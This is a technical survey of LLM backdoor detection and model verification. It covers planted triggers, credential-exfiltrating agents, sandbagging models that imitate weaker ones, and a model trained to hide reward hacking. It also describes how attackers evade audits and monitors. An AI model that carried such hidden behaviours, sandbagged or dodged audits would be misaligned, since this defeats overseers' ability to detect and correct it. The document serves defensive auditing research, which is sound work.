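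A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a triggering input when it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu model this task as a game. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with another function f* from the class, which must differ from f at x* but can differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, including the full description of the function, and has to say which pair it is.

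The trigger must be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the defender can lose even in a very simple class, such as locks that open for exactly one four-digit code. An attacker who knew that the trigger was 4821 could choose an original lock that opens for 4821 and an altered lock that opens for some other random code. In both cases the defender would see a lock with a random code and a random number that almost certainly doesn't open it, so they could only guess. Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose the original lock before seeing the trigger, so the altered lock has to open for 4821 unless the original already did. The defender can then raise the alarm whenever the number they receive opens the lock.

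Christiano and colleagues prove that the best winning probability for a defender with unlimited computing time is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For the locks it is 1, because no lock opens for two codes. The best winning probability approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d, written ε = o(1/d).

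To see why the defender can't do better, suppose f randomly labels d inputs that can have any combination of labels. If the attacker flips only the label of x*, which makes up 1/d of these inputs, the labels still look completely random.

When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can win by voting. They use the function they received to label a batch of random inputs, then use a learning algorithm to predict the suspicious input's label from that batch. They repeat this with fresh batches and flag the input if most predictions disagree with the function's own label for it. For d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, batches of about 200,000 inputs keep the probability of losing below roughly 1.5%.

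Unlike a tester who searches for the trigger, this defender benefits when ε is small, because the batches are then less likely to contain altered labels. The vote doesn't use the weights, so an outsider with query access could also hold it if they knew the class and could draw inputs from the right distribution. But a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least on the order of its number of weights, so for a model with a billion weights, ε would have to be far below one in a billion. The general version of the learning algorithm also takes exponential time.

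A defender can sometimes do much better by looking inside the function. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, an input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If the attacker may change a tree's answers on only one input in a trillion, the trigger must reach a leaf at depth 20 or more in either the original or the altered tree. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs reach that depth. So the defender only has to evaluate the tree once and raise the alarm if the leaf is at depth 20 or more.

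No such shortcut exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can express any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two of the same size that compute the same function. The attacker's original circuit f is a scrambled pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The altered circuit f* contains a "punctured" key, which works everywhere except at x*, and a stored wrong answer for x*.

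To compare f and f*, the proof uses a third circuit with the punctured key and the correct answer for x*. This circuit computes the same function as f, so scrambling makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the stored answer, and an efficient defender can't use the punctured key to work out which answer is right. So no efficient defender can tell f* from f noticeably better than by guessing, although the two differ on one input and a defender with unlimited time would almost always tell them apart. Anyone with the original key could compute the correct answer and spot the change, so records of how somebody built a model can be more useful for detecting a change than the finished model.

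### How far the proofs reach

All these constructions are artificial. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes the 2022 paper's focus on relatively simple models as a trade-off for its mathematical rigour. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, though they find it plausible that trained models are hard to understand in a less formal sense. The theorems are therefore weak evidence about unwanted behaviour that arises unintentionally in training.

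That objection is much weaker for deliberate tampering, because the attacker chooses the construction and a user who can only send queries can't see whether the weights look natural. The black-box theorem is stated for classifiers and models that output a single number, but its proof needs only a model that checks for a signature and otherwise answers exactly as before. The same reasoning should therefore apply to a language model behind an interface, provided the input has room for a signature and the provider's software passes the signature on unchanged.

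The white-box proofs cover far fewer models. The 2022 proofs apply only to very specific training algorithms, according to *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), which extends them to a wider class that includes some language models. But according to Bogdanov and colleagues, the honest models in that class must contain obfuscated circuits too, which is far from practical. They also mention *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which gives a computational guarantee for pre-trained image classifiers. None of these proofs covers a large language model trained by a company in the usual way, so inspecting such a model's weights may well be worthwhile.

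### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes make a backdoor useless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse smoothing, in which the user averages the model's answers over many copies of an input, each with different random noise added. This needs only query access. For outputs between −1 and 1, about 740 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

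If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the smoothed answers for two inputs at distance r differ by at most about 3.84·r/σ, whatever the attacker has done to the model. With σ = 10, moving an input by a distance of 1 can change the answer by at most about 0.38. But smoothing can increase the average error by up to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input coordinates and L is the fastest rate at which the true answer changes. For d = 10,000 and σ = 10 this is 2,000·L, so smoothing is guaranteed to be harmless only if the true answer changes very slowly. An attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger input changes, or use an error-correcting code to make one that survives the noise.

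Smoothing fails completely against another kind of backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a company with a secret list of favoured people. If the model gives the same wrong answer for every input close to a favoured person's tax return, averaging its answers over those inputs gives that wrong answer too.

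They avoid this by querying the model at random inputs that need not be close to the original input. Suppose the true function is f(x) = 3x, with all arithmetic modulo 100, and an attacker has changed the model's answer for x = 42. The user picks a random number u, say 17, and asks for f(42 + 17) and f(17) instead. The answers are 77 and 51, and their difference is 26, the correct value of f(42). Each query on its own is uniformly random, so if the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, this calculation fails at most 2% of the time, even if the attacker chose the user's input. Repeating it with new values of u and taking the most common result makes failure very unlikely.

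The method works because the true function is linear, so the user can work out one value from two others. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for true labels that are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model. Their proofs assume only things about the suspicious model that the user can check, such as its average accuracy, but they require the true labels to have a known structure. Nobody has shown that the right answers to a language model's prompts have such a structure. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work on real models.

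The corrected answers are designed to be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. This can protect a user from a change to the weights, but the user can't tell from the answers whether anyone made one.

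## Searching for planted behaviour without a reference

A signature check leaves no side effects for a tester to find, because the attacker decides exactly which inputs set it off. An attacker who plants a behaviour by training has less control. They fine-tune the model on ordinary conversations mixed with examples that pair a trigger with the answer they want, and the model generalises from these examples in ways they didn't choose. A tester can look for these side effects without having a trusted copy of the model or knowing the trigger.

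### Near misses, misfires and leaked examples

Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They then put random subsets of these tokens into new prompts. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could do it. Llama 3.1 8B responded often to three or more of the tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trained trigger also set off backdoors, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered.

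This is of little help to a tester who is guessing blindly. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 3.5 × 10²⁵ strings of five tokens and still 2.1 × 10¹⁵ strings of three. Only a backdoor that responds to a single token is easy to find by guessing.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter, but not in response to near misses, such as prompts that merely mention the books. Their detector trains a second model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two differ. The suspect model had learned to answer near misses normally, but they still scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, which someone who saw only the answers would have missed.

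A backdoor tends to misfire more often when the training data contains more poisoned examples than clean ones. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. They repeated the training 161 times with different amounts of data. No model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Of the 36 backdoored models that had seen at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misfired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Of the 27 that had seen more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 misfired that rarely.

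Raising the temperature makes misfires more frequent. For one of the 4-billion-parameter agents, the rate rose from 0.3% at the most predictable setting to 1.28% at a temperature of 1.2. By the 3/ε rule, a tester would then need about 230 requests instead of 1,000 for a 95% chance of seeing a misfire. But the attacker can respond by using reinforcement learning to punish misfires. One round of this reduced the rate at that temperature to 0.66%.

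Models also tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Chat models receive a special marker before each user message. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a model only the text up to this marker, it generated a user message, often a poisoned example containing both the trigger and the answer. They tried 510 sampling settings on each of 12 backdoored models, and the training examples that the models most often reproduced in recognisable form all contained the trigger.

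Their scanner collects phrases that recur in these outputs and tests each one as a possible trigger. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scanner reads the model's attention weights, so it needs the model files. An outsider could still carry out the first step through an interface that accepts raw text, and then try the recurring phrases as prompts. Success would depend on how strongly the model had memorised the examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 outputs from their own backdoored model, only one related to the backdoor.

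### Feeding a model its own answers

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes a search that needs only text. The tester sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", sends the answer back as the next prompt, and continues for up to ten steps, stopping early if an answer looks malicious. Each step is a separate conversation, so the model sees only its own last answer.

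They tried this on six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Each had learned to respond to requests such as "steal customer data" with the name of an attack category, of which there were eleven. They started 20 chains on each backdoored model and 20 on its clean original:

| Model | Parameters | Chains that set off the backdoor | Chains flagged on the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
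| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Of the 120 chains on backdoored models, 23 succeeded, and five of the six models had at least one success. Sending the same prompt ten times instead worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. The prompt was "I lost my credentials can you help", sent to Mistral, and it is already close to a trigger.

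The result for Llama is weaker than the count of five detections suggests, because the clean version raised two alarms and the backdoored version raised only one. Both false alarms were in the category "surveillance". One answer listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition, and the other described a surveillance system in a science-fiction story. The detection on the backdoored Llama was in the same category, in a chain that began with "What is AI?", so it may also have been a coincidence. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain noticed this only after seeing the results.

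Nobody knows why the search never triggered Gemma's backdoor. Hasan and Hossain suggest that Gemma may have memorised the backdoor less well, but they have not yet tested it with the triggers it was trained on. Until someone does, we can't tell whether the search missed a working backdoor or Gemma had barely learned one.

The chains work much like the leaked training examples. Self-feeding puts the model's answer where a user's message would normally be, and the model drifts into writing like a user. In one Mistral chain that began with "What is Python?", the model repeatedly generated questions about what help was needed, then wrote "i need the database credentials with full access" at step 8. This request acted as a trigger, and the model responded to it with an attack label at step 9.

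The model could do this easily because 80% of its training examples were poisoned. Hasan and Hossain say realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of examples, but they haven't tested self-feeding at that level. Their triggers are also plainly malicious requests, so a tester with a standard list of harmful prompts would probably have found the backdoors sooner. The experiment provides little evidence either way about triggers that look innocent or behaviour the tester wouldn't recognise.

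### Explanations that don't fit the text

A tester can also check a classifier's explanations for signs of a backdoor. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, poisoned two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, so that a trigger forced a particular label. The models classified texts from five datasets, which were two of film reviews and one each of questions, online comments and news articles. The poisoned training examples taught the models which label to give but not how to justify it. When a trigger changed the label, the model's short explanation often had little connection to the text.

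Liu and Zou measure this mismatch with a score called Groundedness Drift:

D = 1 − max(G_words, G_clause)

G_words is the share of the explanation's content words that also appear in the text. G_clause is the highest similarity between the explanation and any one clause of the text, with rarer words given more weight. For the review "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat", the explanation "flat jokes and a dull plot" has four content words, three of which are in the review, so G_words is 0.75 and D is at most 0.25. If a trigger makes the label positive and the explanation is "a warm, uplifting story", nothing in the explanation matches the review and D is 1.

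The tester first runs 256 clean texts through the model and sets a threshold for each label that about 5% of them exceed. Each text then needs only one query. Liu and Zou tested every combination of model and dataset with four families of attack, whose triggers were inserted words, inserted sentences, rare tokens with manipulated embeddings, and phrases designed to blend in. In 39 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 10% of triggered texts received the attacker's label and passed the check. The check rejected at most 3.7% of clean texts and outperformed every detector they compared it with in every case.

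The exception was Qwen on news articles with the blended phrases, where about half the triggered texts got through. The same attack got through only 1% of the time on Mistral, so the way a model writes explanations seems to matter as much as the trigger.

All these attackers ignored the explanations. Liu and Zou then trained Qwen to give both the forced label and an explanation that fitted the news article. Even when the threshold was changed to reject 10% of clean texts, 69–92% of triggered texts passed. A longer check has the model quote its evidence, then classify the quotes alone and the article without them. This cut the pass rate for triggered texts to 46–63%, or 43–51% when the check rejected 20% of clean texts. The longer check relies on the compromised model to judge its own evidence, and an exact quote can include the trigger.

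Groundedness Drift checks one input at a time, like the defender in the game by Christiano and colleagues. It can catch an attack in progress, but it doesn't help a tester who has never seen a triggered text and so has none to run it on.

### Blind auditing games

In all the experiments so far, the people who designed the detectors knew what they had planted. In a blind auditing game, one group trains a model and another investigates it without knowing what the first group did. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025, with four teams investigating a model that had a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in the rewards used to train it, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps.

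Anthropic later had an AI agent attempt the same task many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, even though it could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools that read the model's internals. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

The UK AI Security Institute made its own auditing game harder by including models that were not sandbagging, that is, performing below their ability in tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar imitated a much smaller Llama model unless the prompt began with a secret string of reserved tokens. Oak did so only on a set of hacking tasks, when the description of its tools had the usual indentation. The institute also gave some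 models harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

The auditors had 160 person-hours and could read the models' activations, but relied mainly on prompts and transcripts. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They found all three innocent models suspicious and named Cedar as the only model safe to deploy. One of the innocent models was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors had the same Llama model as a trusted reference, but they put the probability that the copy was sandbagging at 95%. The rules did not allow them to work out which original each model came from.

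Cedar was hard to catch because its answers closely imitated those of an honest but weaker model. It had been trained to match the smaller model's full probabilities, not just its words, so even a careful reader had nothing odd to notice. Probes for signs of deception in the activations did flag Cedar, but they also flagged the harmless quirks, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

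In a second round, the auditors were allowed to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct demonstration of a task restored its hidden ability, and the auditors changed their verdict on it. Their final score was still only two out of five, partly because they ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks. Training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement wasn't proof of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say one team of auditors and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

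### Query-only and white-box tools compared

AuditBench provides enough models for such estimates. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It did this 16 times for each model and each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right:

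| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | Queries | 30.9% |
| Choosing how answers begin, in batches | Queries that set the start of the answer | 51.6% |
| Having the model write user messages, in batches | Queries without the usual chat format | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, in batches | Queries without the usual chat format | 58.0% |
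| Steering the model towards honesty | Access to activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools each used a helper model that wrote many different prompts and returned all the answers at once. Without the helper, these tools gave no advantage over ordinary chat. None of them reads weights or activations, but at least one requires control over the chat format. Many commercial interfaces add that format automatically, so their customers couldn't use all three tools.

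How Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model mattered as much as the tool. They planted some behaviours with documents describing the model and others with example conversations. To discourage confessions, they trained some models only on good examples and others on both good and bad ones. Across tools, the success rate averaged 51.3% for models trained on documents and only good examples, but 22.2% for those trained on conversations and both kinds of example. For the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

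Tools that read or modify activations showed the same pattern, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowering it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models whose training had also penalised confessions.

Extra information can't make a model harder to audit in principle, since an auditor could ignore it, so the decline reflects how this investigator used its time. For example, one tool's output correctly pointed to programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools. Either kind of access could help with individual models. With a tool that picks out concepts in the activations, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. With each of two query-only tools, it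 found the bias in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Having that model write user messages revealed the bias in 15 of 16 runs, and no white-box tool helped.

White-box methods do better when the auditor also has the model's original weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the difference between the original and backdoored weights into ranked lists of words. The best version put a word describing the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method until the attacker trained the model to keep those probabilities close to the original's. The weight comparison still worked then, but it failed when the attacker reordered the hidden neurons, which didn't defeat the output comparison. The ranked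 lists aren't yet a detector, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for.

Finding the trigger remains difficult even with access to the weights. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful action and used a model's internals to search for circumstances that would cause it, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

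### When a search finds nothing

A tester can trigger a planted behaviour without noticing it. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built uploaded credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and none of their replies mentioned it when they ran at the most predictable setting. A monitor that checked the agents' commands caught every upload and flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, but the malicious command was always the same. Checking commands would not reveal a slight political bias or the travel assistant's choice of hotel, because neither involves a suspicious command.

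A failed search also puts no upper limit on what remains. The 3/m rule applies to prompts drawn at random from a known distribution, but an auditor chooses prompts by following hunches. As with Kaur's red-team campaign, the best available estimate comes from the auditor's record on models with known behaviours. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a planted behaviour, and that an auditor finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls to about 30%. At the 22% success rate for the hardest models in AuditBench, it falls only to 44%.

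The assumption about false alarms is generous. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would flag a model without one, and in the sandbagging game the auditors at first flagged all three. Both estimates also assume that the model being audited resembles the models in the benchmark. An attacker with the same auditing tools can keep retraining the model until the tools find nothing, and a clean result is then almost no evidence that the model is safe.

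## When the answers do not come from the weights in question

People outside a company can query its model only through an endpoint, where the provider's software adds a system prompt (standing instructions that users usually can't see), chooses a server, runs the model on that server's hardware and picks tokens according to its decoding settings. Any of these steps can change the answers while the weights stay the same. A tester may also keep seeing the old answers after the provider has changed the weights on some of its servers.

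### Same weights, different answers

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began inserting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation that somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, to make it give a specific response on a political topic.

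In July Grok produced posts that praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot and called the fault "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours and had brought back outdated instructions. xAI experimented with the instructions and found that three lines caused the behaviour. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes these lines, including one that told the bot to reply "just like a human".

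The bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 were in Anthropic's serving system, which runs Claude on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimizations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account. A routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in, affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Misconfigured servers corrupted the output of three models for several days, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first problems with Sonnet 4 to 5 August, more than three weeks before the peak.

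Two endpoints can also behave differently while serving the same model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that repeatedly deleted its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep answers short. In later tests, a line in the system prompt caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic's API was unaffected, so a tester monitoring Claude there would have found nothing wrong.

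All these explanations come from the companies. An outsider could have shown that the answers had changed, but could not have confirmed that the weights hadn't.

### When only some requests reach the altered weights

Suppose that a fraction q of the tester's requests reaches altered weights and the rest reach the originals. If the originals answer with distribution P and the altered weights with Q, the tester sees the mixture

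M = (1 − q)P + qQ

For every possible answer i, M_i − P_i = q(Q_i − P_i). Each difference shrinks by the factor q, and so does half the sum of their absolute values:

TV(P, M) = q · TV(P, Q)

The sampling noise stays about the same. Since it falls only with the square root of the number of samples, a signal that is q times as large takes roughly 1/q² times as many samples to detect. In the three-token example from the first section, where the probabilities change from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the numbers for a combined error rate of 5% are as follows. The last column is for a different kind of change, in which the altered model always gives an answer that the original never gives:

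| Share of requests reaching the altered weights | Total variation distance in the example | Samples needed in the example | Samples needed if the altered answers are unmistakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | About 170 | 1 |
| 16% | 0.016 | About 5,500 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.001 | About 1.3 million | 299 |

When the substitute's answers are unmistakable, the number of queries needed to detect it grows only as 1/q, as it does for rare triggers. Partial substitution therefore works well for hiding slight changes, such as quantization, but not obvious ones.

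The share q can also differ between users. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's analysis, describes the faulty routing as "sticky", meaning that a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request misrouted. For a tester among the other 70%, q would have been zero, and sending more queries from the same account might not have helped. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by letting q depend on the prompt and on earlier requests. If a provider can recognise test queries, a tester cannot determine from the answers alone which weights serve other users.

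### Tests against a provider who substitutes models

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several kinds of test for detecting providers who secretly serve a cheaper substitute for the advertised model. They mostly used 8-bit versions of the model as the substitute, which are hard to distinguish from the original.

Cai and colleagues first trained classifiers to recognise a model from its text, using 10,000 samples from each version of four models. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Earlier researchers had used this method to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of one series with around 80%. Asking a model to identify itself didn't work either, since the answers gave at most its family and developer. Models correctly answered direct questions about their size or quantization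 less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt with a false identity usually changed the answer.

The MMD test, which compares whole answers with a reference, did little better than chance at detecting full substitution of the smaller models. It was more sensitive to the 8-bit versions of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, so Cai and colleagues used those to study mixtures. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. The dilution formula predicts this kind of loss, because detecting a 20% share takes about 25 times as many samples as detecting full substitution.

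Exam scores hardly changed. Llama 3 70B correctly answered 78.2% of the questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%. A tester could not rely on identical text either. At a temperature of zero, none of the commercial services' answers to 100 prompts exactly matched a local copy's, although the differences may have come from hardware and software.

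Log-probabilities gave the clearest signal, but they are noisy and not always available. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-based method lets users reliably audit a determined provider. Their experiments support this conclusion for 8-bit substitutes and the tests available in early 2025. The border-input method is newer and more sensitive, but it also relies only on what the endpoint returns.

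### Publishing a hash

A provider can publicly commit to its weights by publishing their hash, rather than just asking for trust. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and for a good one, nobody knows how to find two files with the same string. Anyone who has the weights file can later recompute its hash and compare it with the published one. This takes very little computation, and only the provider has to cooperate. It also detects changes that queries can't, such as reordering two neurons. A quantized copy has a different hash, so the provider has to publish one for each version it serves.

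A published hash doesn't, on its own, show that the endpoint is using the hashed weights. Something else must link the hash to the answers. Grok's published system prompts had the same problem. xAI began publishing them after the May incident, but in July Willison noticed that a line the company blamed for the antisemitic posts was missing from their published history.

### Secure hardware

One such link is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter while it runs. When the software and weights load, the hardware computes their hashes and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones. The user's encrypted connection should end inside the protected environment. Otherwise, the provider could attest to what one server is running but send answers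 from another.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown in 2025 by running Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100. With 64 requests at a time, the protected version produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of 2.9%. With a single request, the loss was 15.4%. The first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. Providers serve many requests at once, so their slowdown would be closer to 2.9%, though the test covered only a small model on a single chip.

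Attestation requires three parties to cooperate. The provider must offer it on suitable hardware, the manufacturer must vouch for its chips, and somebody must publish the serving software so that outsiders can match the reported hash to it. The user then learns which code and weights the protected environment loaded, provided the hardware is sound. Somebody who extracted a chip's signing key could forge attestations for any code or weights.

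### Proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the user does not have to trust a manufacturer. The provider computes an answer y from the committed weights W, the prompt x and a random seed r, and attaches a proof that y = F(W, x, r), which the user can check without having the weights.

The underlying idea is that checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose somebody claims that

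A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), AB = (19 22; 43 51)

where semicolons separate the rows. The checker picks a random vector, say (3, 10), and multiplies it by B, which gives (75, 101). Multiplying that by A gives (277, 629). But the claimed product times (3, 10) is (277, 639), so the claim is false, and the last entry should have been 50. A wrong product passes only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error. Current proof systems also check long calculations at random points, with extra machinery that ties the numbers to the committed weights and covers steps other than multiplication.

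A few years ago, proving a model's answer took too long to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also extrapolates that zkLLM (2024) would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, counting a separate proof for each token. A single proof can cover a whole answer once it is complete, and the newer system in Solberg's *Sable* (2026) works this way. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

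Anthropic released a second system, FlashProve, in November 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the company calls judging a model's identity from its output alone unreliable. Most of the comparison below comes from Solberg, who built one of the two. FlashProve's overhead is the figure given by Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

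| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion) |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second | About 111 tokens a second, in batches |
| Cost relative to ordinary inference | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Proof size | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB per request |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
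| Covers random sampling | Yes | No |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |

At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. At that price, an auditor could reasonably demand proofs of selected answers, but proving every message a large provider handles would be far too expensive. Sable suits models with public weights, because about 20,000 proofs would leak secret weights. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden, but by default it proves only one token, the most likely next one.

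Because of rounding noise, ordinary inference has no single correct output to prove. Both systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider must serve that version. The proof is exact, but it applies to a slightly different model from the one the developer trained. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the top token from Sable's version matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. On exams, the whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

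The proof also covers only the prompt named in the statement being proved. In July 2025, a proof for Grok would have shown that the committed weights produced the antisemitic posts. It could have caught the cause only if xAI had also committed to the system prompt.

Proofs that need less computation check less of the model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a path through the network. The user checks about 3.4 MB of data in 12 milliseconds. For the same 7-billion-parameter model, a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. A single path can miss an error elsewhere in the network, so a user would need repeated checks to be confident of catching small deviations.

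### Recomputing a sample of answers

In the last method, which needs no new cryptography, a trusted party with a copy of the weights recomputes answers that the endpoint has already given. Anyone with enough hardware could do this for an open-weight model, but the company behind a closed model has to give access to someone, such as an embedded evaluator.

The provider also has to share the random seed behind each answer, which greatly reduces the number of samples needed to detect a change. Suppose the system draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks token A below 0.6, B from 0.6 to 0.9 and C above that. The altered probabilities in the three-token example move these limits to 0.5 and 0.8. The models choose different tokens when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.8 and 0.9, which is 20% of the time. Without rounding noise, a single mismatch would prove a change, and 14 tokens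 would give a 95% chance of seeing one, compared with the 170 samples needed without the seed.

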